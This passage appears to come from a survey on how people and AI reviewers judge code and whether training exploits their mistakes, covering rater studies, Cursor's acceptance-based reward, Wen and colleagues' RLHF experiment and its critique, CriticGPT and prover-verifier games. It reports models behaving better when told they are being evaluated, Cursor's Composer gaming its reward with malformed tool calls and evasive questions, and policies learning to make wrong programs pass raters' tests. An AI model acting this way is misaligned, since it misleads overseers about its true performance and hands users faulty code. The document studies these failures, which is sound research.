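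Some newer models seem to behave differently when it is clear that they are being evaluated. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports results from a benchmark designed to tempt models into shortcuts in general, not only test exploits. Claude Fable 5.2 took shortcuts in about 10% of attempts, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. In one environment, adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings tentative, but they suggest that a low rate in an obvious test may not carry over to ordinary work.

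## How well people judge code, and whether training exploits their mistakes

Tests rarely measure whether code is readable or does what its user had in mind, so developers also use people's judgements of programs. They can train models on votes between two programs or on records of which suggestions programmers accept. They can also design an automatic reward that imitates how people check code. The reliability of all three methods depends on how often people approve wrong code.

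### How people check code they did not write

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) watched 12 programmers, 11 of them students, judge answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other. Each question came with one answer by a person and one by ChatGPT. The participants had 20 minutes, enough for about five questions on average. They could search the web and run code, but they could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT.

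Ten of the 12 participants said they checked the answers for flaws in the logic, seven looked up unfamiliar terms and four compared the two answers. All 12 ran code from at least one answer, but they still missed 39% of the wrong answers. Seven said that ChatGPT's clear and thorough explanations had convinced them, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant link between expertise and missed errors, though with 12 people only a strong link would have shown up.

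Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly, so choosing among its answers at random would have meant picking a wrong one about 63% of the time, which makes the 77% less bad than it sounds. On average, participants also rated the human answers as more correct.

These participants knew they were looking for mistakes, whereas programmers at work often aren't looking for them. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, two-thirds of them undergraduates, five programming tasks with a security risk. Of these people, 33 could use an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and the other 14 could not. The table shows how many solutions in each group were secure.

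| Task | With assistant | Without assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a string | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a whole number in C | 21% | 14% |

Each person in the group without the assistant accounts for seven percentage points of that group's result, so the gaps on individual tasks are uncertain. When the researchers combined all five tasks and adjusted for experience, the effect of the assistant had a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. This is weaker evidence than the paper's abstract suggests.

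In the survey, people with the assistant rated their solutions as more secure on average than people without it did, on every task. Within the assistant group, those who trusted it most did worst. On the file task, participants with insecure solutions rated their trust in the assistant at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those with secure solutions.

Running the code did not always expose its flaws. The assistant gave one participant a function for signing messages. The participant added a missing import, wrote some tests and submitted the function once it passed them. It worked but was insecure. Another participant's tests of a C function missed an integer overflow and a block of memory that was one character too short. Tests like these check whether a program does its job on ordinary inputs, and a security flaw usually has no effect on those inputs.

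### Checking something shorter than the program

Some researchers have proposed that people review a short statement of what a program should do, rather than the program itself. One such statement is an assertion, a line of code that raises an error if a condition is false. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions with assertions written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and asked whether each assertion described the function correctly.

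One function returns the elements common to two lists, sorted and without duplicates. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it correctly returns [1]. The faulty assertion compares this result with [1, 1], which keeps the duplicates from the first list, so it raises an error. A developer who used the assertion as a test would reject a correct program.

The participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. Their confidence was around 4 out of 5 in both cases. If someone started with equal numbers of correct and incorrect assertions and kept only those a participant approved, 59% of the remaining assertions would be correct, a small improvement on 50%.

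Written explanations did not help overall. Poor explanations reduced the odds of judging the code correctly by 42% compared with accurate ones, and they raised reviewers' confidence from 3.99 with no explanation to 4.25.

Reviewers' beliefs about who or what wrote the code also affect how they judge it. In the eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), 12 participants (37.5%) changed their criteria when the code was labelled as written by a language model. Those with more trust in AI expected fewer logical errors and more style or consistency problems, while those with less trust expected more logical errors. Raters who do not expect logical errors will presumably look for them less. This is a good reason to hide who or what wrote a program, as the study of open-source maintainers did.

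### What a preference vote measures

*BigCodeArena* (2025) introduced a platform where users give two models the same request, run both programs and vote for the one they prefer, without checking either against a specification. To check the votes, two experienced programmers judged 470 of the comparisons again, with up to ten minutes for each. One agreed with the original voters 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%, while the two programmers agreed with each other 83.2% of the time. The voters therefore agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other.

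This consistency concerns which program people prefer, and correctness is only part of that. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analysed the platform's votes and found that 41% of its comparisons between models were near-ties, compared with 17.6% on Chatbot Arena, a similar site for general conversation. The paper's explanation is that even when people can run the code, they also weigh readability, efficiency and the look of the interface, which can favour different programs.

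*WebCraftBench* (2026), a benchmark for web applications, used human votes to check its automatic scores. Its developers first had six people review and correct all 200 votes in the sample, because they did not trust that the original voters had been careful. The automatic scores then agreed with the corrected votes on 168 of 197 pairs. Among the 50 pairs with the largest differences in score, they disagreed only once, when the human vote favored a polished application that crashed when a user tried its main function over a plainer one that worked.

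That is a single case, and votes do carry information about correctness. Across 31 models, *SWE-IF* (2025) found that combining whether code works with whether it follows instructions on matters such as style predicted human preference substantially better than either did alone. A reward model trained on votes would therefore learn to give working code a higher score, but it would also learn to raise the score of bad code that looks good.

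### Accepted suggestions as a reward

Programmers who use an assistant provide many more judgements without being asked. In many editors, the assistant shows a suggestion and the programmer presses Tab to accept it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how Cursor, a code editor company, turns these key presses into a reward. Its suggestion model handles over 400 million requests a day.

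In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

The model should show a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance, which has an average reward of 0.15, but not one with a 10% chance, which has an average reward of −0.15. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion, among other things. The company releases an updated model to users every one and a half to two hours and collects new data from it.

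The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Almost all of the gain came from showing users fewer suggestions they would have rejected, which is useful but isn't evidence that the code improved.

Users also decide very quickly whether to press Tab. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open re-creation of Cursor's method, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user has not pressed the key within ten seconds. That is long enough to see whether a line looks right, but seldom long enough to test it.

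Several studies have found that factors unrelated to correctness affect whether developers accept code suggestions. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, varied when suggestions appeared. Professional developers accepted 4.9% of suggestions shown immediately, 15.4% of those shown after a fixed delay, and 18.6% when the delay adapted to their recent behaviour. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) trained a small network to predict acceptance before a suggestion appears, and it was right for 92% of a balanced set. Its most important inputs included the editor version and the share of earlier suggestions the developer had accepted.

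*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) cites earlier work in which the acceptance rate correlated strongly with how productive programmers felt. But none of these studies measured how many accepted suggestions contained mistakes, so we can't tell from them whether training on acceptance makes such mistakes more or less common.

Cursor uses slower signals for its coding agent, Composer. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a training cycle of about five hours and reports that an updated agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, while dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Whether an edit stays is better evidence than a key press because the user has had time to run the code.

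Composer nevertheless learned to exploit its reward. AI Beat's *The agent learns to dodge* (2026) summarises two incidents from Cursor's account. In the first, Cursor had filtered out of the training data any malformed tool calls (commands an agent uses to edit files or run programs). Broken calls therefore carried no penalty, and the agent learned to produce them on hard tasks. In the second, the reward penalised unwanted edits, so Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and its rate of editing fell sharply.

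In both incidents the agent avoided having its code judged by not writing any. Users are more likely to notice an assistant that keeps asking questions than one that has become better at writing wrong code that looks right.

### Training against the raters' habits

Wen and colleagues tested whether training can have that second effect. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder, an open model with seven billion parameters, on about 2,100 reference solutions from APPS, then trained it with reinforcement learning on a similar number of problems. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed its problem's two simplest APPS tests. The simplest tests were those that the most programs from the starting model passed. Passing both tests predicted a rater's verdict almost as well as another rater's verdict did.

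The researchers hired 20 students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, and had each judge ten programs as training. They dropped those who had cheated or been careless, which left ten raters. For the main study they chose 250 problems and collected judgements of programs written before and after the reinforcement learning. A rater had ten minutes for each program and could write and run tests. Raters did not know which model had written a program, and no rater saw the same problem twice. The interface blocked copying so that raters could not paste the code into a chatbot.

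Raters stated how confident they were that the program was correct, in steps of 25%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. After training, their approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher, although the share of correct programs had barely changed.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' verdict was wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Raters approved a wrong program | 29.6% | 47.9% |
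| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

The second row covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in the mix of problems cannot explain the increase. Laziness among the raters cannot explain it either, since they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

With only ten raters, the statistical evidence is thin. Nine of them made more errors after training, and a paired test on the size of the increase gave a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. The evidence that errors increased is stronger than the evidence for how much they increased. If training made no difference and each rater were equally likely to get better or worse, at least nine of the ten would change in the same direction only about 2% of the time.

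The confidence ratings are harder to interpret because they affected raters' pay. A correct verdict earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%, an incorrect one earned $1 or $2 respectively, and "unsure" earned $2 either way. A rater with no idea whether a program was correct would therefore average $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by answering "unsure". The researchers set the payments this way to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the ratings as probabilities. Even so, most of the increase in wrong approvals with the trained model was at 75% confidence, perhaps because raters knew the problems were hard.

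### What changed in the programs

In one APPS problem, each person in a queue has a single note of 25, 50 or 100 roubles to buy a 25-rouble cinema ticket. The program must decide whether a clerk who starts with no money can give everyone change. The starting model's program compared each person's note with the two before it. Raters quickly saw that this fails at the front of the queue, where there are no earlier notes. The trained model's program was also wrong, but its flaw was less obvious. It passed all five tests its rater wrote.

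This was typical of the cases Wen and colleagues describe. Wrong programs from the starting model usually failed the first test a rater tried, while wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests. A program could pass those tests without being any closer to correct. On another problem, the trained model's program convinced its rater but passed only 26.8% of the full APPS tests, while the starting model's program, which the rater rejected, passed 58.3%.

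The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions, which divide a program into named parts, and more branches and nested loops. Raters who could not follow the logic relied on running tests, which the model had learned to pass.

The reward favoured programs that pass simple tests, and the raters mainly wrote simple tests, so the mistakes that remained after training were largely ones that such tests don't catch. This can explain most of the rise in false positives without assuming that the model learned to persuade raters. The loss of readability is harder to explain, because the reward didn't depend on style.

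Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded the model only for programs that passed every APPS test. On 160 of the problems, correctness improved, and false positives rose far less than under the two-test rule. The raters' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely. Reinforcement learning alone therefore did not make wrong programs much more convincing, and the weak reward seems to have been necessary for the larger rise in false positives.

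The researchers then tried to detect the problem with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Other researchers had deliberately trained a model to write faulty programs in response to a trigger, and a similar probe had detected those programs almost perfectly. The probe did little better than guessing on the model trained with the two-test rule.

### The critique of the experiment

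The other half of the paper covers question answering, where a model chooses between two answers about a long story and argues for its choice. The results were similar, with false positives rising by about 24 points under each of two reward models. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work but found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*.

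The reward models received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the story. They could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check it. The policy received only the opening of the story, and GPT-4o classified more than 86% of these shortened stories as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to argue plausibly. In Chandna and colleagues' reproduction, the trained policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

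They then repeated the training with one of the two reward models, this time giving both the reward model and the policy the full story. The original policy, a version of Llama 2, could not process that much text, so they replaced it with Llama 3.1. They also had the policy reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%.

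This shows that the original result depends on its setup but does not isolate the cause. When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. So the missing text cannot be the whole explanation, although they attribute the reward hacking entirely to it. The change of model or instructions must also have mattered.

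In the programming half, the policy saw at most 384 tokens of each problem, which cut off about a third of the descriptions, and its programs were also limited to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit on program length may have pushed the policy towards dense code, since an unfinished program would fail its tests, and that raters would then have found the code harder to follow. They did not train a programming model or repeat any of the human evaluations. In the forum version of the critique, they say they would be "somewhat surprised" if these limits explained most of the programming result.

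### The reply

The same version of the critique includes a reply by the original researchers. They say they deliberately built flaws into the reward to imitate flawed supervision, but did not intend the model to deceive people. They never instructed it to mislead anyone, gave it no examples of deception and did not directly reward deception. On this view, misleading behaviour is unintended as long as nobody asked for it, even if the reward is easy to exploit.

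They also defend the setup as realistic. Several popular training tools cut long inputs, and many companies cannot afford longer ones, though the largest laboratories may be able to. Withholding the story from the reward model imitates a rater who has no time to read a long article. They accept that where intended behaviour ends is debatable.

The reply is reasonable about intention but less convincing about realism. A hurried rater can still look up a quotation, and the study's raters had access to the story. The paper had also presented its method as a standard RLHF pipeline and mentioned neither the shortened inputs nor the missing story, so readers could not have known that the policy was usually unable to find the right answer.

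### What survives for code

The programming result is better supported than the question-answering result. Its reward came from running the program, so it was not affected by the missing information that severely weakened the other reward models. About two-thirds of the problem descriptions were complete, and the control shows that the policy could learn to write more correct programs when the reward required it. If the control used the same length limits, as seems likely, those limits alone cannot explain the increase in false positives. They are still a plausible cause of the less readable code.

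The experiment supports a narrower claim than its title. The programming reward was a rule about two tests, so no reward model learned from raters, and the policy never received a human judgement during training. The result is direct evidence that optimising against a weak test suite can make wrong programs harder for people to catch, but only indirect evidence about RLHF on code. A reward model trained on real verdicts might have learned other rater preferences, such as one for clear structure, and kept the programs readable.

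That narrower finding applies to much current training, in which coding models learn from test results. If the tests are as simple as those a reviewer would think of, human review adds little protection, because it repeats a check the policy has already learned to pass. A reviewer who tries unusual inputs or insists on readable code adds more protection.

Nobody seems to have repeated the human study. The closest later work replaces the raters with a model. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) compares two versions of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 421 short Python problems, one rewarded for passing tests and the other for the approval of a strong AI judge. It counts how often each version writes invalid Python, which cannot run. Running the programs clearly separates the two versions, but judges that only read the answers are much less sensitive to the difference. The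 paper also tests a simple remedy, which counts a judge's approval only if the code passes a syntax check.

A proper replication for code would need complete problem descriptions, a generous length limit, more than ten raters and a reward model trained on real human verdicts. It would also need a stronger policy, because the model in the original study solved only about a third of its problems at the start, and raters may find a stronger model's rarer mistakes even harder to spot.

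## Model-written critiques and more readable solutions as aids to raters

Raters with limited time often approve wrong programs, as they did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Researchers have tried to help such raters by giving them a second model's list of claimed faults, called a critique, and by training the policy to write solutions that are easier to check.

Critiques are useful because confirming a fault is usually easier than finding it. A rater might not think to test the leap-year function `year % 4 == 0` on 1900, for which it wrongly returns True. If a critique identifies this error, the rater can confirm it by running the function once. But a critique can also contain false claims, which waste the rater's time or lead them to reject good work.

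### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested the idea on summaries that answered a question about a passage. They trained OpenAI models to imitate human-written critiques. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game.

In the main experiment, raters listed every fault they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others saw eight model-written critiques that they could accept, edit or ignore. Raters who saw critiques listed about 50% more faults, but they might have accepted false claims. The researchers therefore asked people to write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had planted in each. Raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. Their longer lists were also about as accurate,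 since the people who wrote the summaries judged 71% of the listed faults valid when raters had critiques and 73% when they did not.

The models could sometimes detect that an answer was flawed but not write a critique explaining why, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. This limits the method, because raters can check a described flaw but not a score given without an explanation.

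### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained their critic, a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT, with RLHF instead of imitation. Most of the training data came from bugs that people had inserted on purpose.

1. **Inserting a bug.** A contractor edits a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT and describes it as if they had caught it in a review. In the paper's example, a function should return *n* separate empty lists. The contractor changes it to return the same list *n* times, so that adding an item to one adds it to all. The contractor also checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
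2. **Comparing critiques.** The same contractor compares three model-written critiques and their own description of the bug. They rate whether each critique caught the bug, whether it missed other serious problems, and whether it included trivial complaints or invented faults. They also rate its overall quality.
3. **Fitting a reward model.** The reward model learns to predict the overall ratings.
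4. **Training the critic.** Reinforcement learning shifts the critic towards critiques that the reward model scores highly.
5. **Searching for a critique.** For each new program, the system generates 28 critiques and selects one.

A critique consists of passages quoted from the code, each followed by a comment. The search repeatedly forces the critic to quote another passage, samples several ways to continue, and extends the two that the reward model scores highest. It then selects the critique with the largest value of

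$$\text{reward model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

Suppose one critique makes two claims and scores 1.0, and another makes five claims and scores 0.4. With λ at 0.1, the first ranks higher, with a total of 1.2 against 0.9. With λ at 0.3, the second ranks higher, with 1.9 against 1.6. The developers can adjust how many faults the critic claims without retraining it. In the standard setting, CriticGPT quoted four passages on average.

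### Why a known bug makes ratings more consistent

To compare two critiques of ordinary code, a rater has to check every claim and work out what both critiques missed. Raters who can't find the bugs themselves will struggle to see what was missed. If the code has a known bug, the rater can also check whether each critique mentions it, which is much easier.

McAleese and colleagues report in their appendix that contractors agreed much more often on whether a critique caught the known bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. The contractors also often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall when the code was a poorly rated ChatGPT answer with no reference bug, but they agreed much more when the code had an inserted bug and a description of it.

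This consistency seems to matter for training. In an evaluation with GPT-4 as the judge, critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse on both inserted and naturally occurring bugs. The researchers suspect that inconsistent ratings made the reward model worse. However, a known bug helps raters judge only one claim in a critique, and they still have to check the others themselves.

### The file-path check

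One of the paper's examples uses a task from Perry and colleagues' security study, in which a function must open files in the folder `/safedir` and refuse all others. ChatGPT's solution checks whether the file's full path starts with `/safedir`.

CriticGPT's critique identified this as insecure because someone could create a folder with a similar name. For instance, `/safedir_private/passwords.txt` also starts with `/safedir`. According to the critique, a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location) could also get around the check. Its suggested fix was Python's `commonpath` function or "a more robust method". `commonpath` compares whole folder names, which solves the first problem, but it does not follow links, so the second would remain.

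The full critique also listed the function's read-only file access as a problem, although the task never asked for writing to files. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the critic overstated the issues other than the vulnerability. A rater who accepted every point would have been right about the vulnerability but would have judged the rest of the code too harshly.

### What CriticGPT found

For comparison, contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT also wrote critiques. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. They still caught far fewer inserted bugs than either CriticGPT or an ordinary version of ChatGPT prompted to write critiques. McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons, in order of importance: the contractors made fewer comments, they sometimes did not know the libraries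 involved, and some of the bugs were very hard to find. The researchers also say that some people could surely outperform the models.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of unaided people in 63% of comparisons on naturally occurring errors. An earlier rater had already noticed these errors, so the test set probably favoured people.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more comprehensive critiques of these errors than people working alone, and other contractors preferred the assisted critiques 60% of the time. The assisted critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented faults than CriticGPT's, but more than those of people working alone. The assisted contractors mainly filtered CriticGPT's claims, often deleting its comments and seldom adding any.

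The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the help of the critique. The reviewers said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24% of these cases. In a separate check without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree.

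The difference between 24% and 6% combines two effects, because the critic's output determined which answers people reviewed again and also showed them what to look for. Some reviewers may also have believed false claims in the critiques. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reports that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing an invented fault.

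### Limits of the evidence

None of these results directly shows that critiques help raters tell correct programs from incorrect ones. McAleese and colleagues tested this in an experiment described only in their appendix. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick which of two solutions to a hard competition problem passed its tests, without running any code. Giving them critiques of both solutions did not significantly improve their accuracy.

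The researchers suspect that the comparison was lopsided, because they had sampled many solutions to find correct ones but gave contractors only one critique of each. They also used an early critic without the search. A stronger critic could plausibly do better, but the experiment still gives reason for caution because it covers the kind of code that people find hardest to judge.

The main results also come from short programs. Answers with inserted bugs averaged about 400 tokens, and the critic could not move between files. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder to find than natural ones. Each could be described in one place, while a natural bug may depend on several distant parts of a program.

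Better ratings are meant to train a better policy, but the researchers did not test whether they do. They say that an ideal experiment would compare policies trained with and without critiques for the raters, but that it would be too expensive. They also warn that a critic with consistent biases could pass them on to many raters, and the policy would then learn from those biases.

### From helping raters to reviewing code

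By late 2025 OpenAI had turned the idea into a product for programmers. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that comments on pull requests. Unlike CriticGPT, it can read the whole repository and run code. In a test with GPT-5, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms with these abilities than when it was given only the changed lines.

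CriticGPT's search could favour longer critiques, but this reviewer deliberately leaves some possible bugs unmentioned because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues want each comment to have a positive expected value:

$$p \times S - V - (1 - p) \times F$$

Here *p* is the chance that the comment is correct, *S* is the time a correct comment saves, *V* is the time it takes to check the comment, and *F* is the extra time lost to a false alarm. Suppose a bug would take 60 minutes to fix later, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm distracts the reader for another 10. On average, a comment with an 80% chance of being correct saves a net 36 minutes, while one with a 20% chance loses 6. A comment that is certain to be right, but points out a typo and saves one minute of later work, loses a net 9 minutes.

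False alarms matter less in an automatic check that supplies a reward during training, because nobody has to spend time on them. OpenAI lets such checks be oversensitive and gives them extra information about the task. It trains the reviewer for programmers separately, partly because a policy trained to score well with a single shared verifier could learn behavior that makes the reviewer worse.

### How often programmers act on the comments

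At OpenAI, where the model reviews every pull request, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. Over 80% of reactions to comments were positive. These figures show that programmers found many comments useful, but they don't measure how many were correct. A programmer may follow a harmless but unnecessary suggestion, or ignore a correct one about something trivial.

The rate was 46% for pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 53% for those written by people. The agent and the reviewer are the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. Trębacz and colleagues consider the two rates similar and take this as a sign that the model has not learned to evade its own reviews. But the rates cover only problems that the reviewer mentioned, and it would not comment on a problem in a shared blind spot. In another test, the reviewer's ability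 to find known bugs fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code when it had less computation.

Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, looked at 54,713 comments by three commercial agents in open-source Python projects. Developers had marked 72.9% of the comments by GitHub's Copilot as resolved, compared with 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for Codex. This is a looser standard than a code change, since a developer can resolve a comment without changing anything. About 88% of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex concerned functional defects, compared with 18% of those from Copilot. Many of Copilot's resolved comments were about documentation or alternative approaches.

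The researchers also read 470 discussions of comments that developers had left unresolved. In 114 of them, the developer had in fact accepted the suggestion. In 112, the developer explained that the code was intentional, and in 67 the agent was wrong. Only about 7% of unresolved comments received a reply, so the reasons for ignoring the rest are unknown.

### How many faults the reviewers miss

Measuring missed faults requires a list of known ones, and several benchmarks provide them. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) and *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) both use problems that human reviewers had raised. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) turn SWE-bench issues into pull requests that each contain a known defect. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) collects bugs that people had confirmed and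 fixed, and counts a bug as found if one of the reviewer's top five comments identifies it.

| Source | Known faults | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| *Studying Quality Improvements* | Quality improvements suggested by human reviewers | 10% (ChatGPT) |
| *Code Review Agent Benchmark* | Issues raised by human reviewers | About 40% |
| Pereira and colleagues | Defects based on SWE-bench issues | About 33% (strongest systems) |
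| *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* | Bugs people found before merging | 79.6% (best agent) |
| *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* | Bugs people found after merging | 64.2% (best agent) |

The studies used different models and tasks, so the range from 10% to 80% does not measure progress over the year. Human reviewers often raise matters of taste or design, which another competent reviewer might leave out. The two rates for confirmed bugs are more comparable. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, did worse on bugs that human reviewers had missed, where a rater would most need help.

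Scoring critiques against a list of known faults also gives no credit for finding new ones. ChatGPT raised many problems that the human reviewers had not mentioned, and about 40% of these were meaningful. The other 60% would have added work for whoever had to check them.

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested whether AI reviewers accept wrong programs. They chose 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, all of which passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. They classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, mainly by the stronger tests from *SWE-ABS*. Three Claude models, which could run code and write tests, reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort.

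| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Across all models and effort levels, the reviewers rejected wrong patches 41% of the time (205 of 495 reviews) and correct ones 9% of the time (27 of 315). Wrong patches are much rarer in practice than in this sample. By the researchers' count, the stronger tests reject about 17% of Django patches that pass the original tests. Among 1,000 such patches, reviewers with these average rejection rates would reject about 69 wrong patches and 71 correct ones, so a rater who trusted every rejection would be wrong about half of them.

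These results may make the reviewers look worse than they are. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original issue may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks, so accepting them could be reasonable. Without those patches, the data no longer support the finding that more effort reduces errors. Two of the three researchers also work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses this kind of review.

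### Training solutions to be easier to check

While a critic leaves a hard-to-follow solution as it is, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) changed how the solution is written in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first showed that training a GPT-4-family model on grade-school problems with a reward only for correct answers made its solutions longer and eventually almost unintelligible, even though the answers were still right. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging solutions written after less training.

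In a prover-verifier game, a large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely they are to be correct. The prover plays two roles, depending on its instructions. In the helpful role, it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role, it should write wrong ones that do so. Training alternates between the two models:

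1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, with an answer key supplying the labels.
2. The prover trains in both roles against that verifier.
3. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, join the verifier's training data for the next round.

A solution that fools one verifier therefore becomes training data for the next. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution sets up the steps correctly but miscalculates 5 × 9 as 36. A later one makes Shawna five times as old as Aliya, and all its arithmetic after that is correct. This mistake is harder to catch because a reader has to check the solution against the problem to see it.

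The game is designed to have two properties. Completeness means that the helpful prover always writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that no prover of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an ideal version of the game has both properties at equilibrium, though real training only approximates this.

The reward that worked best depends on the difference between a solution's verifier score and the average score of its batch. Any solution that is not above average gets −1, whether or not it is correct. An above-average solution gets the difference as its reward if it suits the prover's role, and minus the difference if it does not. The table applies this rule to four invented solutions.

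| Solution | Verifier score | Relative score | Helpful reward | Sneaky reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong but convincing | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct but hard to follow | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Obviously wrong | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a correct solution that is hard to follow gets the same reward as an obviously wrong one, and less than a slightly convincing wrong one. This gives the prover a strong incentive to write clearly, but the prover can also lose reward for solving a problem.

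### The effect on raters and the cost in accuracy

Seventy-five raters judged solutions, with a limit of 45 seconds each, to test whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. The analysis used 15,983 judgements and left out four raters who did no better than chance. Raters judged the helpful prover's solutions from later rounds faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged these about as well as solutions from the model before any reinforcement learning, so the game avoided the loss of readability that comes from training on answers alone but did not make solutions easier to judge.

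The game also produced only about half the gain in accuracy that came from training on correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy in the earlier results at about 60% for the game and 80% for correctness-only training. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. They acknowledge that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but more readable, so the comparison may exaggerate the game's benefit.

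There is less evidence that the sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch. This evidence comes from a pilot with ten raters who saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. If the finding holds, a sneaky prover could plant faults for training critics, instead of contractors like those who inserted bugs for CriticGPT.

The game's success also depends on the size of the verifier. Training worked when the verifier had roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training was unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over the rounds. All of these experiments used grade-school problems with known answers, not code or proofs, which usually take a rater much longer than 45 seconds to check.

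### Separating the solver from the explanation

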